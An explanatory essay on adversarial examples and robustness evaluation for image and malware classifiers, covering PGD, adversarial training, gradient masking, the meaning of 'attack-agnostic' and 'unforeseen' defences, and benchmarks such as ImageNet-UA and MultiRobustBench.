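# Attack-specific and attack-agnostic defences: what a model gains, pays and risks by assuming future attack types in advance

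## Adversarial examples and how models are trained against them

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets them wrong, although their true label or meaning has not changed. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) give a well-known example in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They added a computed pattern to a photograph of a stop sign, and an image classifier labelled the result a yield sign, although it looked the same as the original to people.

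Anyone defending a model against adversarial examples has to decide how much to assume about the attacker. One approach is to guess which alterations the attacker will make and train the model on them. The other is to look for a defence that doesn't depend on that guess. Both approaches use the same vocabulary, mostly from work on image classifiers, and both are compared with a method called adversarial training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a way to produce adversarial examples with little computation and trained networks on them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned that training into a worst-case optimisation problem, and later defences build on or compete with their version.

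### Encoder and classifier

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those it receives from the layer below, and these new numbers are a representation of the input, meaning the network's internal description of it. Near the bottom of the stack, the representation stays close to the raw pixels. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) write in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that representations become more compressed and more abstract further up.

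It helps to cut the stack in two. Call the lower part the encoder, h, and the upper part the classifier, g. The encoder turns an input x into a representation h(x), the classifier turns that representation into a label, and the whole network f is one followed by the other:

f(x) = g(h(x))

The network can be cut at different points. In its experiments, *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) cuts it either just before the last fully connected layers or at the end, at the scores for each class.

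An attacker can change only the input x. To flip the label, that change must alter the encoder's output h(x) enough for the classifier g to assign a different class. A defender can therefore try to make h(x) less sensitive to changes in x, or to widen the margin between classes in g. Defences differ considerably in which of these they attempt.

### Perturbation sets

The definition of an adversarial example must limit what the attacker may do, since an attacker with no limit could just replace a picture of a stop sign with one of a yield sign. This limit is the perturbation set S(x), which contains every altered version of x that we assume the attacker may produce. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) define adversarial examples formally in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. If a network f correctly classifies an input x with true label y, an adversarial example is any x′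 in S(x) for which f(x′) ≠ y.

This definition allows perturbations other than small changes to pixels. Kaufmann and colleagues also build perturbation sets from warped images and overlaid snowflakes. But most of the literature uses one of two simpler sets, which limit the distance between x and x′.

The L-infinity ball of radius ε contains every x′ in which no number differs from the original by more than ε. The radius is the attacker's budget. Digital images usually store each colour value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets the attacker raise or lower each value independently by up to 8 levels, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

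The L2 ball instead limits the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. This total may not exceed the ball's radius, so an attacker can change one value a lot or many values slightly.

*VanillaBench* (2026) draws on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image models, where the usual budgets for the CIFAR-10 dataset are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, and each photograph is made of 3,072 numbers. Shifting all 3,072 by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. But an L2 budget of 0.5 allows a single value to move by half its full range, which the L-infinity budget forbids. Neither budget covers all the changes the other allows, so preparing for one does not automatically prepare a defender for the other.

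The definition also assumes that y is still the correct label for every x′ in S(x), which is false if the attacker's budget is large enough. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker allowed to change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any image into a uniform grey square.

### Projected gradient descent

An attacker must find a member of the perturbation set that fools the model. The set is too large to try every member, so attacks follow the gradient of the loss, a number that is high when the network assigns little probability to the true label. Training computes how the loss changes with the weights and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attack holds the weights fixed, computes how the loss changes with the *input*, and adjusts the input to raise it.

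Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard procedure for this. (It climbs, despite the name; it descends on the negative of the loss.) Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, uses the usual recipe for the L-infinity ball:

1. Start from a random point in the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each input value.
3. Move each value by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss, ignoring how steep the gradient is.
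4. Project: pull any value that has left the ball back to its edge, and any value outside the valid pixel range back into that range.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and L for the loss, one round is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2. With these settings, if the random start moves the red value from 120 to 123 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the next three steps take it to 125, 127 and 129, and the projection returns it to 128. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign, which can happen because the other 3,071 values are changing at the same time.

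The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single large step of this kind from the original image.

PGD may stop at a local peak of the loss when a higher one lies elsewhere in the ball, so evaluators often run it several times from different starting points and keep the worst result. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The result is good evidence, though they acknowledge that it can't rule out isolated peaks that PGD never reaches.

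### A worked example

With a linear classifier in two dimensions there is no need to search, because the worst shift can be written down directly. Let the classifier compute the score

s(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5

and answer "positive" when the score is above zero. Take the point x = (0.6, 0.3), whose true label is positive. Its score is 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the classifier is right, with a margin of 0.4.

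Now suppose an attacker has an L-infinity budget of 0.1. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker reduces x₁, which has a positive weight, and raises x₂, which has a negative weight, each by 0.1. The shifted point is (0.5, 0.4), and its score is 1.0 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.1. The attack reduces the margin by 0.3, leaving 0.1. Because no allowed shift lowers the score further, the perturbation set contains no adversarial example.

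The attack always lowers the score by the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. At a budget of 0.15 the drop is 0.45, which is more than the margin, so the shifted point (0.45, 0.45) scores −0.05 and the classifier gets it wrong.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic to explain why images are vulnerable. The effect of a shift adds up across all the inputs, so it grows with their number even when the budget for each is tiny. They trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in 784-pixel images. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of images given the worst shift at a budget of 0.25 per pixel.

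### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training builds the attack into the learning process. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training data small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each example with the highest loss the attacker can cause:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over x′ in S(x) of L(g(h(x′)), y) ]

where θ covers the weights of both h and g. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. If training drives the inner maximum close to zero for some input, then no permitted alteration of that input fools the network. The guarantee covers S(x) and nothing outside it.

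In practice, training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of training data, the procedure runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered inputs. It has to generate new adversarial examples each time because the old ones targeted weights that have since changed. Seven steps of PGD require seven extra gradient computations for every weight update, and these account for most of the method's computation.

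The linear classifier shows the effect of this pressure. At a budget of 0.15, the weights (2, −1) fail on the example point. Suppose training changes the score to 2x₁ − 0.8. The point (0.6, 0.3) still scores 0.4, but the absolute weights now sum to 2, so the worst shift lowers the score by only 0.3 and leaves a margin of 0.1. The new classifier achieves this by ignoring x₂, so it loses any useful information x₂ carried about other points.

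Mądry and colleagues justify the alternation with Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient at the inner maximum is a valid direction for lowering the outer objective under certain smoothness conditions. Real networks don't quite meet these conditions, and PGD only approximates the maximum, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the researchers' experiments.

The search in the inner step is necessary. Goodfellow and colleagues tried random noise of the same size as a control. Their network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples without special training and 17.9% after training on such examples. Two versions trained on noise misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%, so training on noise had almost no benefit. Random changes raise the score about as often as they lower it, and they rarely produce the combination that causes an error. The type of search also matters. When Mądry and colleagues trained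 on single-step FGSM examples at large budgets, the networks overfitted to those examples and showed no resistance to PGD.

### Measuring the result

A defended model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attack replaces each input with the worst version the attack can find in the perturbation set.

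Kaufmann and colleagues report clean and robust accuracy for ResNet-50, a common image network, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With ordinary training, the network reached 76.1% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy against PGD at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. A version adversarially trained at 8/255 reached 54.5% clean accuracy and 38.9% robust accuracy.

Measured robust accuracy always depends on the attack used. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy. At a budget of 8/255, the same network scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty, because the stronger attacks found more adversarial examples. Any reported figure is therefore an upper limit on the true one, so RobustBench tests every model it lists with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues,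 2025) cites 70.69% as the robust accuracy of a recent state-of-the-art defence on CIFAR-10. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the 45.8%, but robustness has improved, although the newer defence still fails in nearly three cases in ten.

Attacks also depend on how much access the attacker has to the model. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence, and can compute gradients directly. An attacker in the black-box setting can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Papernot and colleagues showed that this is often enough. They queried an image classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, trained a substitute network on the labels it returned, and attacked the substitute. MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the resulting examples.

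### Gradient masking

PGD needs a useful gradient. In gradient masking, a defence removes that gradient, so PGD fails and the measured robust accuracy rises, whether or not the model has become harder to fool.

A one-line change can "defend" the linear classifier this way by making it output 1 for positive and 0 for negative instead of the score. The output is then flat everywhere except at the boundary between the classes, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves from its starting point. At a budget of 0.15, PGD succeeds only if its random start happens to be misclassified, which occurs less than 1% of the time. But the decision boundary hasn't moved, so (0.45, 0.45) is still an adversarial example, and an attacker who uses the gradient of the original score finds it immediately.

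In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients. Where a defence contained a step with no usable gradient, they ran the real network forwards but replaced that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient backwards. Their attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the other in part.

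They also listed symptoms: a single-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box attack despite having strictly less information, or random guessing finds adversarial examples that PGD missed. Two other symptoms are that a larger budget does not lead to more successes and that an unlimited budget does not lead to success every time.

Masking can also happen by accident. Mahmood and colleagues trained ordinary networks, with no defence, to recognise filled-in bubbles on ballot papers. Some became so confident that rounding in the computer's arithmetic made the output exactly 1.0 and the gradient exactly zero. For one small network, this happened at the first step of PGD on all 500 filled-in bubbles they tested. Changing the loss that the attack maximised avoided the problem. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness evaluation, finds no single procedure that handles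 masking across fixed, randomised, multimodal and agentic systems.

The two ICLR defences that didn't depend on masking were both forms of adversarial training. The one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the new attacks, close to what they had originally claimed. But Athalye and colleagues cautioned that training only on L-infinity examples gives limited protection against an attacker who measures distance another way.

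## What "attack-specific" and "attack-agnostic" mean

Athalye and colleagues' warning was about how an attacker measures distance, which is only one of the things a defender has to make assumptions about. Researchers who call a defence "attack-agnostic" usually mean that it avoids one of these assumptions, and they don't always say which.

Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2019) use both terms in *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks*, a paper on defending a malware classifier that reads the sequence of API calls (requests to the operating system) a program makes while it runs. They call a defence attack-specific if it requires adversarial examples generated by the attack it defends against, and attack-agnostic if it works against all types of attack without needing such examples.

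This definition of "attack-agnostic" contains two separate claims. The first is that the defence can be built without adversarial examples, which a reader can check against the description of the method. The second is that it works against every attack, which no experiment could settle because no experiment includes every attack. "Works" must also be a matter of degree, since the best result Rosenberg and colleagues report is a fall in one attack's success rate from 99.9% to 15%.

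Their nearest-neighbour defence needs no knowledge of the attack algorithm, but it does need the attacker's changes to be small. The system finds the API sequence in the training data that is most similar to the program's and returns the classifier's score for that sequence instead of scoring the program itself. Rosenberg and colleagues call it attack-agnostic because setting it up requires no adversarial examples. They explain that it should work because attackers make as few changes as possible, so most of an altered malware trace still matches the malware it came from. An attacker who pads the trace with enough harmless calls could bring it closer to a benign program, and the defence would then return the wrong score.

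### Four assumptions about an attacker

It is clearer to split "the attack" into four parts. A defender may assume something about each:

- the attack algorithm, meaning the procedure that searches for an input that fools the model, such as FGSM or PGD;
- the shape of the perturbation set, meaning the kind of change the attacker can make, such as shifting every pixel a little, warping the image or inserting API calls;
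- the size of the perturbation set, meaning the budget, such as 8/255;
- the attacker's goal, meaning which error the attacker wants. An untargeted attacker is content with any wrong label, while a targeted one wants a particular label.

The attacker's goal gets the least attention, because most image research assumes an untargeted attacker. Malware research is different. Rosenberg and colleagues consider only attackers who want malware to pass as benign. They dismiss the reverse as making no sense in real life, although an attacker might want antivirus software to delete a rival's program. One of their defences depends on this goal. It searches for short runs of API calls that appear in adversarial examples but rarely in benign programs, without comparing them with ordinary malware.

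The algorithm and the shape are easy to confuse because an algorithm's name often implies a shape. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, a later survey (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021), lists what the common algorithms minimise or limit. FGSM limits the largest change to any one input value. The Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) is designed to change as few values as possible, however much each one changes. DeepFool searches for the shortest L2 route across the decision boundary. If a network is trained on FGSM examples and then attacked with JSMA, both the shape and the algorithm are therefore new to it. When a network trained on PGD is attacked with an improved version of PGD, only the algorithm may be new.

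The size of a change can also be hard to define. The survey gives the example of a program's call to WriteFile(). An attacker might replace it with ReadFile(), which does a different thing to the same medium, or with RegSetValueEx(), which does a similar thing to a different medium. Neither is obviously the smaller change. A budget of 8/255 has no direct counterpart here, so a defender has to use something like the number of calls altered.

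The table below lists what a defender assumes in eight typical cases. "None" means the defence is agnostic in that respect. Among the methods listed, latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues proposed for unforeseen failures, perturbs the representation h(x) instead of the input x. A purifier is meant to clean an input before the classifier receives it. A certificate is a proof that no change within a given distance can alter the label.

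| Defence | Attack algorithm | Shape | Size | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on one-step attacks | FGSM | L-infinity ball | Fixed budget | Any wrong label |
| PGD training in an L-infinity ball | PGD, as a stand-in for any search of the ball | L-infinity ball | Fixed budget | Any wrong label |
| Training on several attack families | At least one per family | The listed families | One budget per family | Any wrong label |
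| Latent adversarial training | Gradient search on the representation | None for the input; a ball around the representation | Fixed budget for the representation | Any rise in the training loss |
| Purifier trained on attacked inputs | The attacks in the training data | The shapes those attacks use | The budgets those attacks use | Any wrong label |
| Purifier trained on clean inputs only | None | Changes that cleaning can remove | Small enough for the content to survive | Any wrong label |
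| Certificate for an L2 ball | None | L2 ball | Certified radius | Any wrong label |
| Nearest neighbour for malware | None | Edits that leave most of the sequence intact | Small | Malware labelled benign |

No row in the table has "none" in every column. The certificate is the clearest mixed case. Its proof covers every algorithm for searching the L2 ball, including those not yet invented, so it is fully agnostic about the algorithm, but it holds only inside that ball. Rosenberg and colleagues left randomised smoothing, which produces such certificates, out of their malware experiments because an L2 distance makes little sense for a sequence of API calls.

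### An early claim to be agnostic

Chhabra, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) state in *Attack Agnostic Adversarial Defense via Visual Imperceptible Bound* that their method requires no knowledge of the attack algorithm. It also doesn't use adversarial examples.

For each training image, they find the nearest image that belongs to a different class and measure the distance d between the two. They reason that an image moved more than half of this distance would start to look like its neighbour, so they set the noise level for that image at

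σ = d / (2k)

where k is a constant between 1 and 3. They then add random Gaussian noise at this level to make 10 to 20 copies of the image, and train the network to give every copy the output that the original network gave the clean image.

So the method does fix a size, since σ sets how much the training copies differ from the original. The CIFAR-10 results support this. With k = 1 and 20 copies per image, the network classified 83.5% of FGSM examples correctly at a budget of 2 levels out of 255, 70.9% at 4, 44.7% at 8 and 22.8% at 16. Random guessing gets 10%. The undefended network's accuracy fell from 55.9% to 11.1% over the same range, so the defence helps most at small budgets and does little at 16.

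These figures probably overstate how well the defence works, because Chhabra and colleagues computed the FGSM examples against the original network and then tested the defended network on them. They also ran white-box PGD, but reported only how far their method beat its rivals, not the accuracy it reached. In Goodfellow and colleagues' control experiment, training on random noise barely helped against FGSM, which gives some reason to doubt the figures.

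Chhabra and colleagues promise robustness only within their bound at the start of the paper, but conclude that the defence can be used against any attack. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the defence is agnostic about the attack's algorithm but specific about the size of the perturbation. The defence also makes a loose assumption about the perturbation's shape, because Gaussian noise shifts each pixel independently and does not resemble a warped image.

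### Foreseen and unforeseen adversaries

The word "unforeseen" has the same problem as "agnostic", and it does have a formal definition. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal set the algorithm aside and define the term by comparing two perturbation sets. The source set S(x) contains the altered inputs that the defender assumes during training. The target set T(x) contains those that the attacker can actually produce. Then, for almost every input x:

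- the adversary is foreseen if T(x) ⊆ S(x), so that the attacker can do nothing the defender left out;
- the adversary is unforeseen if S(x) ⊂ T(x), so that the attacker can do everything the defender assumed and something more.

The definition takes this form because of two inequalities. Let L_N(f) be the average worst-case loss that adversarial training minimises, with N as the perturbation set. The maximum over a set is at least as large as the maximum over any of its subsets. A foreseen adversary therefore gives L_T(f) ≤ L_S(f), so making the loss on S small also makes the loss on T small. An unforeseen adversary reverses the inequality to L_T(f) ≥ L_S(f), so the loss on S gives no upper bound on the loss on T. Such a bound requires a further condition, and Dai and colleagues derive a bound from how far the representation moves.

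Many papers use the word more loosely, for any attack absent from training. Dai and colleagues give the example of a 2021 defence by Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, who trained a network on images altered within a distance that approximates human perception, then tested it on L-infinity, L2, recolouring and warping attacks that they had not used in training. But their training attack was the strongest of all those tested, and its perturbation set contained a large portion of the others, so the test attacks were close to foreseen in the strict sense.

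### Three hard cases

Suppose a defender trains with PGD in an L-infinity ball of radius 8/255, and the attacker uses PGD in a ball of radius 16/255. The adversary is unforeseen under the strict definition, because the larger ball includes perturbations outside the smaller one. The loose definition is ambiguous here, because training included this attack if "attack" means only the algorithm, but not if it also covers the settings.

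The strict definition also has a gap, because an adversary is neither foreseen nor unforeseen when the two sets overlap but neither contains the other. For example, in two dimensions, S could be an L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 and T an L2 ball of radius 0.12. The shift (0.12, 0) is in T but not S, while the shift (0.1, 0.1), whose L2 length is about 0.14, is in S but not T.

We also can't tell from the sets alone which is more dangerous. For the earlier linear classifier, with weights (2, −1), the worst shift in S lowers the score by 0.3, and the worst shift in T lowers it by 0.12 × √5 ≈ 0.27. With weights (3, 0), the figures are 0.3 and 0.36, so T is more dangerous. A defender who wants to apply the strict definition can replace T with the union of S and T, which strictly contains S. The loss on the union is at least as high as the loss on T, so keeping it low also keeps the loss on T low,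 though this is a more demanding aim. For ordinary use, it is simpler to call an attack unanticipated whenever it can produce inputs outside S, whether or not it can also produce every input in S.

The remaining case is a new algorithm that searches the old set. This adversary is foreseen under the strict definition and unseen under the loose one. I think the strict definition is right about sets, but a defence can still fail against an attack that is foreseen in this sense. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained networks, for example, had no resistance to PGD at large budgets, even though both algorithms search the same ball. The inequality L_T(f) ≤ L_S(f) concerns the true worst case in S, which FGSM had badly underestimated. A new algorithm is therefore a useful check on whether the defender found that worst case, but it provides no evidence about inputs outside S.

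The survey *Generalized adversarial defense against unseen attacks* (2024) sets a different and in some ways stricter standard. An unseen attack should differ as much as possible from the training attacks in its theory and its performance, and adjusting the parameters of the same method doesn't count. PGD with a doubled budget is therefore not an unseen attack by this standard, although Dai and colleagues would call it unforeseen. Conversely, an attack that uses only the label the classifier returns, and never computes a gradient, works on a different principle from PGD. It could well count as unseen by the survey's standard, but Dai and colleagues would call it foreseen if it stays within the original ball.

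The survey's demand makes sense as advice to evaluators, since it proves little if a defence survives slightly retuned versions of its training attacks. It is harder to apply as a definition, because "as different as possible" is a matter of degree, whereas one set either contains another or doesn't. Even a change of parameter can matter a great deal, as when Chhabra and colleagues' network lost 61 points of accuracy after only the FGSM budget changed.

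### New algorithms, much the same set

*Adversarial Purification of Information Masking* (Liu, Lian and colleagues, 2023) shows how the loose definition can mislead. Its purifier, IMPure, divides an image into patches, obscures some of them and rebuilds those from the rest, so that the rebuilt image should carry less of the attacker's perturbation. The paper calls this kind of defence "model-agnostic", using "agnostic" in yet another sense, to mean that the defence leaves the classifier unchanged.

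Liu and colleagues train the main version of IMPure on ImageNet photographs altered by nine attack algorithms and test it on the same nine. To measure its performance against what they call "agnostic attacks", they train a second version on only three algorithms: FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to the gradient steps. They then test this version on algorithms left out of its training. These include DI-FGSM, which randomly transforms the image before computing each gradient, the related MD-FGSM, and two variants of APGD, an enhanced form of PGD.

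The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet classifier behind each version. It omits FGSM, for which the paper repeats the clean accuracy of 86.12%, perhaps by mistake.

| Attack | Used to train both versions? | Trained on three attacks | Trained on nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Yes | 73.78% | 75.70% |
| MI-FGSM | Yes | 62.04% | 66.04% |
| DI-FGSM | No | 62.28% | 68.44% |
| MD-FGSM | No | 47.46% | 57.52% |
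| APGD, cross-entropy loss | No | 72.64% | 74.38% |
| APGD, DLR loss | No | 72.42% | 74.76% |

The purifier never trained on these attacks and still did much better than the undefended classifier, whose accuracy against each was below 3%. This is probably only modest evidence that it can handle unforeseen attacks, because all six algorithms follow the gradient within much the same L-infinity ball. Liu and colleagues set a single perturbation threshold of 16/255 and left the other settings at the software libraries' defaults, which may differ slightly. These adversaries do not count as unforeseen under the strict definition, and most would probably not meet the survey's standard either.

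The numbers fit this reading only in part. The three-attack version trained for 30 epochs (passes through the data) and the main version for 100, so some decline is likely regardless of the attacks chosen. The three-attack version is 1.9 points less accurate against PGD, which both versions trained on, and 1.7 and 2.3 points less accurate against the two forms of APGD, which only the main version trained on. Leaving APGD out of training therefore had almost no visible effect on accuracy against it. The gaps are wider for the other two omitted algorithms, 6.2 points for DI-FGSM and 10.1 for MD-FGSM, so a new algorithm inside the old set can still matter.

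Liu and colleagues could have tested a new perturbation shape without generating more data. Their nine attacks include DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which they describe as constraining the L2 norm, but they left both out of this experiment. The two might not have been a hard test, since both look for the smallest change that fools the model. The main version of IMPure had its highest accuracy against them, at about 84%.

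The experiment is also limited as a test of new algorithms. Liu and colleagues assume the attacker knows the classifier but is unaware of the purifier in front of it. An adaptive attacker, who knows the whole defence, could keep the same ball and budget and search for changes that survive the purifier.

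## How to test a defence against attacks it did not anticipate

Liu and colleagues did not test their purifier against a new kind of perturbation or against an attacker who knew the purifier was there. In a fair test, evaluators withhold whole attack families from the people building the defence and run each family at several strengths. They also check that people can still recognise the altered inputs, and include an attack on the complete defence by someone who knows how it works.

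### What each requirement guards against

Withholding an attack from training achieves little if the defender then uses it to choose a learning rate or decide when to stop training. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) accounts for this with a knowledge set, which contains every attack the defender may use to select a model, so an attack used for tuning counts as known. The defender has full knowledge if this set matches the attacks in the test, partial knowledge if the two overlap, and no knowledge if they have no attacks in common.

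ImageNet-UA, Kaufmann and colleagues' benchmark of unforeseen attacks, scores models on eight core attacks and leaves eleven others for tuning. The separation isn't perfect, because a defender who tunes on Whirlpool, one of the eleven, may learn something about Elastic, one of the core attacks. Whirlpool moves pixels around in swirls, and Elastic also warps the image.

A defence needs to be tested at several attack strengths, because most models look robust to a weak attack and all of them look vulnerable to an overwhelming one. In the first edition of the benchmark, Kang, Sun and colleagues attacked an L2-trained network with Elastic, which warps the image. The network appeared to resist small distortions well, but larger ones showed that its L2 robustness hadn't carried over to warping.

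Stronger attacks are also more likely to destroy what the image shows, and a model shouldn't be penalised for failing to recognise a picture that people can't recognise either. Kaufmann and colleagues had four people label each image at the benchmark's medium strength and took the majority answer. The raters were right on 95.4% of unaltered images and about 91% of attacked ones. Glitch, which greys out an image and shifts its colours in horizontal bars, was an outlier. Raters labelled 80.2% of those images correctly and marked 16% as corrupted or ambiguous, so some of a model's errors on Glitch are probably weak evidence about its robustness.

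Adaptive attacks test whether a defence survives only because nobody has designed an attack for it. *RobustBench* (2020) notes that researchers kept trying new L-infinity attacks on the same few public models by Mądry and colleagues, so some attacks may already overfit to those models. These attacks could do badly against a new defence for reasons unrelated to its robustness. An adaptive attacker designs the attack around the new defence, for example by computing gradients through the purifier as well as the classifier. A fixed list of attacks cannot replace this, because someone has to study the defence first.

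A held-out attack tests whether robustness extends to changes the designers didn't prepare for, while an adaptive attack tests worst-case robustness, using a search tailored to the defence to find errors that standard searches miss. A defence that masks its gradients could pass every held-out attack that relies on gradients and then fail against an adaptive one. A network trained on perturbations within an L-infinity ball might withstand the best adaptive search of that ball and still fail on a warped image. An evaluator can combine the two tests by searching a held-out perturbation set with full knowledge of the defence.

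### How ImageNet-UA builds its attacks

A limit on pixel changes can't describe snowfall or warping, so ImageNet-UA defines each attack by a function A that draws the distortion. It takes an image x and a list of numbers δ, the latent variables, which control details such as the brightness of each snowflake. The budget ε limits δ, not the pixels:

S(x) = { A(x, δ) : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε }

where p is 2 or infinity, depending on the attack. PGD then works much as it does on pixels. It draws the distorted image, computes the loss, follows the gradient back through the drawing step to δ, adjusts δ, and projects it back into its ball. This requires A to be differentiable, meaning that a small change in δ must change the image smoothly enough to give a gradient.

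| Core attack | Effect on the image | What the attacker adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Distorts it in the compressed form used by JPEG files | Values in the compressed image |
| Elastic | Warps it | How far each pixel moves |
| Wood | Overlays concentric waves | Inputs to the waves |
| Glitch | Greys it out and shifts colours in horizontal bars | Colour shifts within each bar |
| Kaleidoscope | Overlays coloured polygons | Fill colours and border brightness |
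| Pixel | Averages colours within square blocks | Degree of pixelation in each block |
| Snow | Overlays snowflakes | Intensity of each flake |
| Gabor | Overlays patterned noise | The sparse grid of values behind the pattern |

The attacks are much weaker without the gradient. Average accuracy under attack was 7.2% when Kaufmann and colleagues used the gradient, and 74.1% when they replaced it with a randomised grid search of 1,000 tries per image.

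Budgets in ImageNet-UA aren't comparable between attacks because they measure different things. For example, the medium setting is 3/255 for JPEG and 15 for Snow. All eight attacks use PGD, so ImageNet-UA varies the shape of the perturbation set but not the algorithm.

### Turning many accuracies into one score

The first edition of ImageNet-UA scores a model on one attack at a time, using a measure called Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness, or UAR. For attack A at six strengths ε₁ to ε₆,

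UAR(A) = 100 × [ Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆) ] / [ ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆) ]

Acc is the model's accuracy under the attack. ATA, or adversarial training accuracy, is the best accuracy a reference network achieves at that strength after training on the same attack.

Kang and colleagues report ATA values of 85.9, 83.2, 78.1, 75.6, 57.0 and 22.5 for Elastic on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. These add up to 402.3. Suppose a model scores 80, 74, 50, 30, 10 and 2 at the same six attack strengths, a total of 246. Its UAR is 100 × 246 / 402.3, or about 61, which means it achieves about 61% of what training on Elastic itself would have achieved, although its average accuracy is only 41%. Because the reference network is a ResNet-50, a better architecture could in principle score above 100.

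The division compensates for differences in difficulty between attacks. At the strongest setting, a network trained on Fog keeps 64.7% accuracy, while one trained on JPEG keeps 1.1%. Summing the accuracies across attack strengths before dividing also keeps the score stable. If each strength had its own ratio, a model with 3.3% accuracy at the strongest JPEG setting would score 300 there.

The range of attack strengths starts where training on the attack barely lowers accuracy and ends where the trained network's accuracy falls below 25% or the images start to confuse people. From this range, Kang and colleagues pick the six strengths whose ATA values best match those of the L-infinity attack. The overall score, mUAR, is the average UAR over six attacks (L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor). These attacks target a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error, so the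 accuracies used to calculate UAR are probably higher than they would be under untargeted attacks.

The later edition replaces UAR with Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy, or UA2, the plain average over the eight core attacks:

UA2 = ⅛ × [ Acc(JPEG) + Acc(Elastic) + … + Acc(Gabor) ]

UA2 uses no reference network, so it is easier to interpret but doesn't correct for an attack that is hard for every model. Kaufmann and colleagues compute it at low, medium and high attack strengths and report the medium figure as their main result.

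An average can hide how the errors overlap. Union accuracy counts an input only if the model gets it right under every attack in the list:

union accuracy = average over inputs of [ minimum over attacks of c(A, x) ]

where c(A, x) is 1 if the model still classifies x correctly under attack A and 0 if it doesn't.

If two attacks each leave a model 60% accurate on the same 100 images, each causes 40 errors. Average accuracy is 60% however those errors overlap, but union accuracy, the share of images the model classifies correctly under both attacks, depends on the overlap. It is 60% if both attacks succeed on the same 40 images, 36% if the errors are independent, and 20% if the attacks succeed on entirely different images.

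The right measure depends on how the attacker chooses:

- If the attacker picks an attack at random, the average gives the expected accuracy.
- If the attacker must commit to one attack for every input, the lowest single accuracy is the relevant figure.
- If the attacker can try every attack on each input and keep whichever works, only union accuracy describes the result.

For example, DINOv2 ViT-large, an image network pretrained without labels, has a UA2 of 27.7%. Its accuracy ranges from 46.2% under the Kaleidoscope attack to 14.2% under Snow. An attacker who can choose the attack for each image can therefore reduce its accuracy to at most 14.2%, and possibly much less.

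### MultiRobustBench

MultiRobustBench is a leaderboard that tests CIFAR-10 models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks. The types include attacks limited by three different measures of pixel distance, colour changes, two kinds of spatial distortion, two JPEG attacks, and attacks limited by an estimate of perceptual distance. For each attack, Dai and colleagues divide the model's accuracy by that of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack, and multiply by 100. They call the result the competitiveness ratio, and rank models separately by its average and its minimum across attacks.

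Among 16 defended models, the best average was 67.76 and the best minimum was 3.30, achieved by different models. The reference accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a minimum of 3.30 means that some attack left even that model with at most 3.3% accuracy, against 10% for random guessing. The minimum depends on the most extreme of the 180 attack settings, so a benchmark with lower limits on attack strength would probably give a higher figure. But the minimum also uses the single worst attack for the whole test set. Union accuracy uses the worst attack for each image, so over the same 180 attacks it could only be equal or lower.

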